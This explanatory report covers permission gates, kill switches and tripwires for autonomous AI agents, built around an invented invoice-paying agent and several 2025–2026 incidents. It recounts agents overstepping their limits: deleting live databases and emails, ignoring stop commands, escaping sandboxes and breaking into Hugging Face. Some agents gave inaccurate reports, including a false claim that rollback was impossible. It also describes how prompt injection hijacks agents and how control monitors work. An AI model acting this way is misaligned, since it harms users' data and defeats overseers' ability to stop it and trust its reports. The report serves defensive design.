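# Permission gates, kill switches and tripwires: letting autonomous AI act on consequential systems

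## What are permission gates, kill switches and tripwires, and what is each for?

Permission gates, kill switches and tripwires are three protections that an organisation can build around an AI agent, which is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. A permission gate is a check outside the model that, before an action takes effect, allows it, refuses it or escalates it to a person, who decides. A kill switch quickly halts an agent and its effects, whatever the agent is doing. A tripwire is an alarm that fires when a person or a program alters, disables or silences a safety control. Safety controls are the code, settings, credentials, monitors and alert routes that limit or stop the agent, so tripwires also cover the permission gate and the kill switch.

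Agents that run commands on a company's servers, change its databases or send its money need permission gates, kill switches and tripwires, while a chatbot that only answers questions has little need of them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a joint guide from the cyber agencies of five countries, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. An organisation that gives agents riskier tasks or broader access needs controls between the agents and the systems they act on.

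### One payment, from proposal to effect

A language model on its own produces text. The harness is the software around the model that passes its requests to tools and returns the results. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* gives much the same definition, and Anthropic adds in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. A tool call is one request to do something, such as run a command or send a payment. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. It emits a structured request, other code carries out the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. Every control described here depends on the request being separate from the operation.

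Take an invented company whose agent pays suppliers' invoices. The agent can make up to 120 payments an hour, of at most $5,000 each, and software outside the model enforces both limits. A single payment goes like this:

1. An invoice arrives by email. The harness gives its text to the model, together with the agent's instructions and a list of tools, one of which sends payments.
2. The model writes a tool call that names a supplier, an amount and a bank account. No money has moved.
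3. The harness passes the call to the permission gate, which lets it through, refuses it or holds it for a person.
4. If the gate lets it through, the harness sends the order to the bank with a credential, a digital key that the bank accepts as the company's.
5. The bank moves the money, and a confirmation goes back to the model.
6. The agent reports that it has paid the invoice.

An agent's report of what it did can differ from what happened. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, which is true only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. Because the report is just more model output, finding out what happened requires checking the bank's records.

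The gate is at step 3, which in a real product can contain several checks in a row. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a customer's own script can block a call, but a call it approves must still pass the rules the software applies afterwards.

The kill switch has to act on the loop from outside and at more than one point, because stopping the model at step 2 doesn't stop a payment order already on its way to the bank. The tripwire runs alongside the loop and monitors the gate's rules, what the credential allows, the logs, how the kill switch is connected and how alerts reach someone's phone. It does not monitor payments.

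### What each control covers that the others do not

A gate limits the harm any one action can do. With the cap in place, the hypothetical agent cannot lose $50,000 on a single misread invoice. But a simple gate checks each action separately, so it would allow a long run of wrong payments if each was below the cap and went to a plausible supplier. The hourly limit would slow these payments but not stop them.

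A kill switch stops harm that is already under way, which limits how long it lasts. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, traces the idea to industrial safety, where automatic systems halt processes at refineries and chemical plants when conditions turn hazardous. The paper stresses that switches vary in breadth, from cutting power to one chip to cutting power to a data centre, and that broader actions cause more disruption. Much of the political argument is about the broader switches. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, as IT Brew reported in *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The company with the invoice agent needs a narrower switch that stops its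 own agent and its own payments.

A kill switch has two weaknesses that a gate lacks. It works only after a person or monitor has noticed trouble, and it cannot recover money that has already been sent. Stopping can also do damage, so engineers choose a safe state beforehand, meaning a condition in which the system can stop without causing harm. Choosing one is mostly easy for an agent that pays invoices, because an unpaid bill can wait a day, but it is harder for an agent halfway through changing a live database.

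Who uses a kill switch, and on what evidence, depends partly on the default. OpenAI rebuilt its procedure after agents in one of its tests attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, so the default, at least on paper, is to stop when in doubt. The monitor responds to the agents' behaviour, whereas a tripwire, in the sense used here, would fire if someone switched the monitor off.

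The case for tripwires is that permission gates and kill switches are software, and anyone with the right access can change them. IT Brew raised the worry that an agent that has already escaped its limits might also turn off its kill switch. An agent that is following instructions can also undermine security. In one hypothetical scenario from the five countries' agencies, an update agent is asked to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. The request comes from a malicious insider with no authority over those logs, but the agent has write access to the whole file system, so it does both and erases a record that defenders rely on.

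A good gate will refuse some of this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes default rules that block the agent from disabling logging or changing its own permission settings. The tripwire detects such a change when the gate misses it, or when an employee loosens a rule and forgets to restore it. It doesn't prevent the change, but it shortens the time during which people wrongly believe the control is still in place.

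Using three controls instead of one adds protection only if they do not fail together. If the gate, the switch and the tripwire all run on one server, under one administrator's password, one fault can disable all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### The older ideas behind the pattern

The pattern is more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a specialist panel's conclusion that the machines then on sale could not support this safely. The panel was worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run his own programs. Except for the malice, an AI agent fits that description fairly well, because it has a valid credential and writes its own programs.

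The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. Anderson drew the list as a grid, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. The invoice agent's row would have "read" under the mailbox, "create, up to $5,000" under payments, and nothing under the gate's own settings.

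Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, because otherwise its verdicts are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If some program can run with the check suspended, that program has become part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in every case.

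The report applied these to a real machine, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program relied on the operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely.

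Some of today's gates don't meet the size requirement. A rule that blocks any payment above $5,000 is a few lines of code, and an engineer can test it exhaustively. Other gates, including the one in Claude Code's automatic mode, use a second language model to judge whether an action is acceptable. Nobody can analyse a large model in Anderson's sense, so the evidence that such a gate works has to come from measured error rates.

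The reference monitor determines only whether a program has the authority to do something, not whether doing it is right. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agents that publish students' marks, gives the example that the core of an operating system cannot distinguish a right grade from a wrong one. Similarly, a payment cap cannot distinguish a genuine invoice from a duplicate.

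Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, explaining that no one knew how to build a system without flaws. Three of the eight matter most for designing gates.

**Least privilege** means giving a program only the access its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. Engineers now use "blast radius" to mean everything an action or credential could damage if misused. The five countries' agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent, similar to the invoice agent, with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in its workflow gains all of that access and can alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because the trusted agent carried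 out every action.

**Fail-safe defaults** means that the system refuses whatever nobody has expressly permitted. The argument for this is that mistakes are more likely to come to light. Suppose the company keeps a list of approved suppliers and leaves one off. The supplier goes unpaid and complains, and somebody fixes the list. If the company keeps a list of banned payees and leaves one off, the money goes out and very possibly nobody notices. A related practice is to fail closed, which means refusing actions when the check itself is broken or unreachable.

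**Complete mediation** means checking every access to every object, every time. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save effort by remembering an earlier verdict. The agencies' guide describes a modern version of this problem, in which a system checks an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, and leaves a stale "allow" for an attacker to exploit. A system also breaks the principle if it checks one route to an object but not another. Claude Code can reach the same file through its built-in file tools or through a general command line, and the University of Vermont warns its users that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Similarly, if the invoice agent can also open the bank's website in a browser, the gate on its payment tool covers only one of the two routes to the bank.

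In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder described a precursor of the tripwire called compromise recording, in which a mechanism reliably shows that a breach has happened instead of preventing it. They gave the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers, but the next person to open the cabinet will see the damage. They thought the idea was of limited use in computers, where a clever attacker can repair the damage and erase the record. The alarm and records of a tripwire on an AI agent therefore have to be somewhere the agent cannot write.

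### A written rule is not a limit

If the invented company typed "never pay more than $5,000" into its agent's instructions, the sentence would probably have some effect, but it would not be a gate. Anthropic's manual for Claude Code says that written instructions shape what the model tries to do, while permission rules enforced by the software determine what it is able to do. The five countries' agencies warn that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to achieve an objective.

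This difference mattered in July 2025, when a coding agent on the Replit platform erased a company's live database during a code freeze. The freeze was a ban on changes that existed only as a repeated instruction, and the agent's credential for the live database worked throughout. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* makes a similar point about stopping, arguing that a convincing order to stop does little if the agent can go on using its tools.

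An enforced limit can work without judging the agent's plans. The clearest example is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. UT Austin teaches students to think of a sandbox as a boundary that holds "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

### Being wrong without showing it

The hardest condition for all three controls is an agent that is confidently wrong, meaning that it is mistaken but shows no doubt that would warn anyone of the error. For example, the Replit agent told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

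Confident error is not the only source of dangerous actions. In its account of Claude Code's automatic mode, from March 2026, Anthropic lists four causes, and the invoice agent can illustrate them:

- **Overeagerness.** The agent understands the goal and goes beyond what its user would approve. A payment fails because the supplier's bank details are out of date, so the agent digs another account number out of an old email and pays that.
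- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges what its action will touch. It takes a reminder for a new invoice and pays the bill twice.
- **Prompt injection.** Text that an attacker has planted in a file, web page or tool result hijacks the agent. A line hidden in a PDF invoice directs the money to another account.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though that was some months before the attack on Hugging Face, which is not easy to file under any one of the four.

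A control that waits for the agent to express doubt can fail in all four cases. An agent that makes an honest mistake is usually confident that it is right. An overeager agent tends to be right about the goal but certain of authority it doesn't have. A hijacked agent may treat the planted instruction as an ordinary part of its job. A misaligned model may not be mistaken about anything, but its assurances still can't be trusted.

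Anthropic's answer to each cause is to block the action. The invented company's cap works similarly. Whatever the cause, it stops a $6,000 payment but lets through a $4,000 payment to the wrong supplier.

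## What has gone wrong when AI agents held real permissions?

In three of the best-documented accidents with AI agents, the agent had working access to something valuable and took a step that nobody had asked for, and no check outside the model stopped it. In two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, such checks existed, but the agents got past them.

### Damage with access the agent already had

In July 2025, a Replit agent erased a live database while working for Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the online-software business. Lemkin had spent nine days building an app by describing to the agent what he wanted. SaaStr puts most of the blame on Replit's use of a single database for testing and for the live app, which Lemkin hadn't known about. An agent with permission to change test data could therefore change the real records too.

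During the code freeze, some of the database queries from Replit's agent came back empty, and it responded by running commands that destroyed the live data, including records on 1,206 executives and roughly as many companies. Lemkin had repeatedly forbidden changes, eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a real freeze. So there was no gate on destructive commands and no separation between test data and live data.

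Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data despite the agent's claim about the rollback. The Stack was less sympathetic to him and pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it had little basis for its firm answer. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged that answer.

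Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, along with a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database, which protects the live data even if the agent ignores an instruction, as it ignored the ones written in capital letters. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

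The second accident happened in late April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, relayed founder Jer Crane's account. A coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it ran into a credential mismatch, which it tried to fix by deleting the storage volume that held the company's live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

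The agent could do this because it found a token, a credential for the company's cloud account, on the machine where it was working. Crane said in heise online's *AI agent deletes data* that the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete live data. Abdelwahab gave the cloud provider Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and largely agreed, writing that the token had access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but the page for creating them didn't make it obvious which one to pick.

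Railway had also protected only one route to the data. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion sent by a program through Railway's API took effect at once. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is meant to close this gap. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API.

Information Age reported that, according to Crane, the latest backups were in the same volume as the live data, and the newest one he could recover was three months old. Car-rental firms lost access to customer records and bookings. Two days after the deletion, Crane confirmed that the lost data was back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, even for customers who haven't set up backups.

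A human-operated kill switch would have been useless here, since nobody can notice a problem and react in nine seconds. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it easy to undo. The invented company with the invoice agent could have the same weakness. Its $5,000 cap applies to the payment tool, so if the agent could read a file containing a more powerful bank credential, the cap would not limit payments made with that credential.

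After the deletions, Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and Cursor's agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The press quoted both statements at length, but like any agent's report, they are model output and weak evidence of the cause. The token's permissions and the record of the deletion request are better evidence.

In the third accident, a person did try to stop the agent. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small test inbox for weeks, and it had performed well. In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reported that it deleted more than 200 emails.

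Yue sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept going. She had to run to the computer it was working on to stop it, according to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, her explanation was that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness compresses a long conversation into a shorter version, which can omit an important sentence. If she is right, she would have learned little about this risk from the weeks on the test inbox, because a small inbox puts much less text into the conversation.

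Two controls were missing. The requirement to ask first was a sentence in the conversation, and no gate held the deletions until she approved them. Her stop command was also a message, so it worked only if the agent acted on it. She needed a switch she could use from her phone that would work regardless of what the model did.

### Barriers that did not hold

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI suspended internal use of a model built to work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model working on a public contest in training small language models efficiently. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model got out of its sandbox and posted there.

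OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. The harm was slight because the post revealed only a useful training method, but a kill switch could not have undone the disclosure.

OpenAI noticed this and other unwanted behaviour because it was monitoring a limited group of internal users, and it paused their access. Before restoring access, the company built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that tracks each run as a whole and can pause it. Tracking the whole run matters because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to a result nobody would approve. For example, if the gate blocks a $6,000 payment by the hypothetical invoice agent, the agent could send two payments of $3,000, each under the cap.

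OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. That judgement is open to question, because in one missed case the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command did no harm only because it timed out.

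OpenAI had deliberately left the same safeguards off when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It was measuring how well its models could attack software and wanted to see their full ability, so it relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents escaped and went looking for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

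They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through its software for sorting security alerts, which uses language models. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI began stopping the test runs. It later deactivated the research model that had done most of the damage (OpenAI, 2026) and delayed some of its largest training runs.

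OpenAI staff had seen earlier warning signs and let the work continue. A team saw some of the behaviour in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and testing resumed after the security team rebuilt it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the earlier observations were. The people who could have stopped the agents lacked a clear rule for when to do so, and OpenAI has since written one.

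OpenAI also had software that monitored its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on this test. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI also used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring, and a monitor tuned to a known attack should do well on that attack. The version OpenAI had at the time may not have done as well.

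### Three actions that a reviewer blocked

Anthropic has published some near misses from its own staff's use of Claude Code in automatic mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that the mode's reviewer, a second model, stopped:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
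- In a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, which are small groups of programs running on a cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors.
- An employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent reached for a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

The third case looks like the PocketOS incident at an earlier stage. The agent was about to grant far more access than the work required. Anthropic says that in each case the agent then found a safer way or asked the user.

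Anthropic was reporting on its own product, in a post announcing that the product would become the default for most subscribers. It chose the three examples and didn't list alongside them any harmful actions that the reviewer had let through at the company. The examples are good evidence that agents attempt such actions in ordinary work, but they don't show how reliable the reviewer is.

### Mistakes and circumvention need partly different controls

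These incidents are hard to sort by motive because nobody can observe an agent's motive directly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the break-in said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It is more practical to sort the incidents by whether the agent went around a working barrier.

By that test, the Replit, PocketOS and email cases were errors, because the agents misused access they already had. PocketOS is borderline, because nobody had given the agent that token for that task. The two OpenAI incidents were circumvention. There is also some evidence that the Hugging Face incident was deliberate. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised, and then continued. Others recognised the same thing and declined to take part.

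An agent can deliberately get past a control while being confidently wrong about whether it needs to. Most of the agents already had the answer the test required, but many kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. It didn't, and according to OpenAI the attacks added nothing to their scores.

Simple limits, such as tokens with narrow permissions, separate databases, delayed deletion and backups stored elsewhere, usually work against mistakes because a mistaken agent isn't looking for a way around them. If every way of deleting data at PocketOS had included a 48-hour delay, the deletion there would probably have caused only an afternoon of minor disruption.

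Circumvention is harder to guard against, because controls have to withstand a long search for weaknesses. The sandbox should expose as few services as possible, the monitors, logs and backups have to be out of the agent's reach, and somebody has to be ready to stop a run on suspicion. Most of OpenAI's repairs after July were measures like these. It is building more isolated sandboxes and arranging its networks so that one compromised component isn't enough to open a path to the internet.

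OpenAI is also trying to remove a reason for the search. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The company now trains models to report a broken or impossible task and stop. This may well reduce attempts, but a change to the model's behaviour can't replace a barrier outside the model.

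Least privilege helps whether an agent is mistaken about its task or determined to finish it, because the agent cannot misuse a credential it cannot reach.

### What case reports cannot show

We can't tell from these reports how often agents fail in this way, because nobody publishes how many agents work with live data or how many of them do damage. Accidents are also reported unevenly. Lemkin, Crane and Yue all wrote about their own on X, where journalists picked them up, but a company that restores its database from a backup the same afternoon has little reason to tell anyone.

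Several reports of one incident may also come from a single witness. The accounts of Yue's deleted emails all rely on what she wrote. One of them, the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), is an entry in an international incident monitor whose summary is labelled as AI-generated. In the PocketOS case, both the customer and the cloud provider, Railway, gave accounts. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement when Railway restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

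Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The review therefore did not cover the warnings in May and June or the intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July, and the public depends on OpenAI's account of those events.

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. The share among all sessions must be much lower, but how much lower depends on how many the software flags. To take two invented rates, if it flagged one session in 100, the 6.3% would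 amount to about 6 sessions in 10,000, and if it flagged one in 10,000, about 6 in a million. Neither result includes harm in sessions that the software failed to flag.

Prevented failures are even harder to count. At Gusto, a company that uses automatic mode, the reviewer has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions would have done harm. Other controls leave no record. If PocketOS had stored a token that could only change web domains, the agent might never have tried to delete anything, and nobody would have known that the narrower token had prevented its database from being deleted.

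## How does a permission gate decide what an agent may do?

A permission gate checks each tool call against something outside the agent: the scope of a credential, a written rule, a numeric limit, a person's decision or a second model's judgement. These are listed roughly from most to least rigid. A rigid gate is easy to test but handles only the cases somebody foresaw, so most organisations need more than one kind.

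### From missing credentials to a second model

The most rigid kind of gate is a credential that doesn't cover the action, like the narrower token that would have protected PocketOS. Sandboxes are about as rigid. Anthropic calls the one in Claude Code safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

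Fixed rules are a little more flexible. Claude Code lets users write rules that allow a tool call, deny it or require a person's approval, and a rule can name commands, files or web domains. Software can also check the amount of a request, its recipient or the number of similar requests in the past hour. The invented company's $5,000 cap and its limit of 120 payments an hour are checks of this sort.

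Approval by a person or by a second model can handle cases that no rule anticipated, though both let some dangerous actions through. Approval by a person is slow and works only if the person reads the request. A second model is much faster, but nobody can list in advance everything it will allow.

The invented company could combine all of these except the second model in a permission table. Where two rows apply, the stricter answer wins.

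| What the agent tries to do | Answer | How the company enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices in the mailbox | Allow | Read-only credential |
| Prepare a payment without sending it | Allow | Fixed rule |
| Pay an approved supplier up to $5,000, to the account on file | Allow, up to 120 times an hour | Software checks payee, account, amount and count |
| Pay more than $5,000 | Refuse | Amount limit |
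| Pay a new supplier, or an account not on file | Ask | A person approves the exact payment |
| Open the bank's website | Refuse | Sandbox blocks the address |
| Change the gate's rules, limits or logs | Refuse | The agent has no credential for them |
| Anything else | Refuse | Default rule |

To catch a payment to the wrong approved supplier, the software would need another record to check the payment against, such as a purchase order that an employee entered before the invoice arrived.

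### How much can ordinary code enforce?

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tried to find out how many of an agent's rules a company could enforce this way. They call a check in ordinary program code a symbolic guardrail, in contrast to a check that relies on a language model. They considered six types:

- checking the details of a call, for instance that the customer who wants to cancel a ticket owns it
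- rejecting output that doesn't fit a fixed format
- enforcing an order, such as no other tools until the customer has logged in
- tracking where information came from and where it may go
- asking the user to confirm, with code rather than the agent triggering the question
- replacing the agent's own wording with a prepared message

The researchers collected rules from three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The benchmarks were for an airline's customer-service agent, a car's voice assistant and an agent that handles medical records. The medical benchmark came without safety rules, so the researchers had language models draft some. Code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 rules that applied to the agents' behaviour, and 88 of those 93 needed only simple checks.

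The other 33 rules concerned matters such as tone, invented facts and common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably detect whether a customer has asked. A company could replace it with a cruder rule that code can enforce, such as blocking compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but then a customer who asks for "some money back" wouldn't be offered any.

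Hong and colleagues then ran agents on the tasks with and without the guardrails, always including the rules in the agents' instructions. Without guardrails, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one rule that code could have enforced. GPT-5 had the lowest rate on the airline tasks, where the older GPT-4o's rate was 52%. GPT-5 also had the highest rate, on medical tasks designed to provoke violations, when it had to compose its own web requests. With purpose-built tools, its rate on those tasks was 62%.

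With guardrails the figure had to be zero, because the checks that blocked calls were the same ones that defined a violation. The figures without guardrails may be somewhat too high, because the airline and medical tests counted a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply the extra information a check needed, even if the action itself would have been fine.

The agents completed more tasks with the guardrails than without them. The share of tasks completed in the car rose from 59% to 72%, and it rose in every other comparison too, although the airline differences were small enough to be chance. The researchers think this is because each refusal came with a message identifying the rule the agent had broken, so it could try again properly.

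Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, got a much lower figure by asking a narrower question. Developers who use Claude Code can put instructions in a plain-text file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and picked out lines with words such as "never" or "must". A language model classified 870 of these lines as security rules and judged that Claude Code had built-in controls that could enforce 144 of them, or about 17%, without extra code.

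Yan considers that figure too high. The classifier was instructed to count uncertain cases as matches, and it tended to accept any rule that mentioned a command or file that Claude Code could block. Two security practitioners who checked a sample rejected most of its matches, and under their strict standard the estimate fell to 4.4%. "Do not run rails credentials" counts as a match because a deny rule can block that command. No built-in control matches "Never commit secrets or tokens", since none reads the content of a commit, a saved set of changes to the code. A rule that allows a command only during a release also has no match, because a deny rule can't check whether the team is making one.

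The two studies disagree less than the gap between 74% and 4.4% suggests, because they counted different things. Hong and colleagues included code that a company could write for itself, and their agents had few tools: 16 for the airline agent and eight for the medical one. Yan counted only ready-made settings, for an agent that can run almost any command. Many of the developers' rules might be enforceable with a custom script, and some teams may already have one elsewhere. Yan's collection method also missed about a third of the security rules in the files. But Yan's main worry is that a developer who types "never" into CLAUDE.md gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it, and that doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

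For the invoice agent, this favours a small set of purpose-built tools. The company can write a thorough check for a tool that only pays suppliers, but would struggle to write one for a general command line that could reach the bank in many ways.

### Why an approval should cover one exact action

Where the table says "ask", the result depends on what the person is approving. UT Austin's lecture gives the bad example of a request to "fix grades and notify everyone". Someone who agrees to that has approved a goal, and the agent will work out the marks and the recipients later. The lecture's alternative is to have the agent prepare the whole action first. For a payment by the invoice agent, it would go like this:

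1. The agent writes out the supplier, account, amount and invoice number, along with the conditions that must hold, such as the invoice still being unpaid. It sends nothing.
2. Software calculates a digest, a short code derived from all of those details. Changing any detail changes the digest.
3. A person reads the details and approves that digest. The approval records who gave it, expires after a set time (15 minutes in the lecture's example) and works once.
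4. Immediately before payment, software recalculates the digest and checks the conditions again.
5. If everything matches, the payment goes out, and the software stores a receipt with the bank's transaction number so that someone can compare it with the bank's records.

Step 4 needs both checks because they catch different errors. Suppose a finance employee approves a $4,200 payment at 10:00. If the agent then swaps in another account number, the digest no longer matches and the payment stops. But if a colleague pays the same invoice by hand at 10:05, the agent's payment hasn't changed, so its digest still matches. Only checking again that the invoice is unpaid prevents a double payment. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the invoice's status changed between the approval and the agent's use of it. The company should also lock the invoice from the final check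 until the agent's payment goes out, or someone could still pay it in between.

If a check fails, the action needs a new request, and the old approval can't be extended to cover it. According to the lecture, silence doesn't count as approval either, so the action doesn't happen if nobody is available to approve it. An emergency route can exist, but it needs stronger proof of identity, fuller logs and a review afterwards.

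The person also has to see what the software will actually do. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or made the screen show something other than the action that ran. The company should therefore build the approval screen from the payment order itself, not from the agent's description of it.

UT Austin sorts actions by their consequences and by how easily someone can undo them, because asking for approval every time would be tedious. An agent can read files and make local edits without approval. Before it sends email, publishes marks or releases software, a person must approve the exact action. Deleting data requires two people or the emergency route.

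### How the reviewer in Claude Code works

Many users of coding agents would rather not approve actions themselves. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second model decides whether to approve them. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, this mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

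In March 2026, Anthropic described three tiers. Tier 1 allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and anything the user has expressly allowed. But when the mode starts, the software drops broad permissions such as "run any Python script", because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer. Anthropic admits that its list of such permissions will always be incomplete. Tier 2 allows edits to files inside the project folder, since people can review those changes in version control. Everything else goes to the reviewer in tier 3, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

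The reviewer is a model that checks each action in two stages. In stage 1, it gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions go ahead at once. If stage 1 flags an action, stage 2 gives the same model the same material and asks it to reason carefully before deciding. Stage 2 allows many harmless actions that stage 1 alone would have blocked. Using both stages takes less computation than reasoning carefully about every action.

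The model's instructions set out three steps. It first compares the action with more than twenty default block rules, which cover actions such as mass deletion, sending data outside and running code from untrusted sources. It then checks for a listed exception, such as installing a package that the project already declares. Finally, it considers what the user asked for, which it must interpret strictly. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and the model must treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to make the fix.

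The reviewer also has to assess what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer assesses the script. Organisations can edit the block rules and exceptions and list the systems they trust. By default, Anthropic's reviewer trusts only the working folder and the remote copies of the code that the project is already set up to use.

Unusually, the reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something, and it removes tool results because they could contain text planted by an attacker. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. When the reviewer received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it caught more dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly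 asked for.

If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, a reviewer that doesn't receive tool results can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. This would be a serious problem for the invoice agent. Its reviewer would receive an employee's request to pay this week's bills and a tool call for $4,000, but not the invoice, so it couldn't detect that the agent had misread $400. The company would need ordinary code to compare the amount with its own records.

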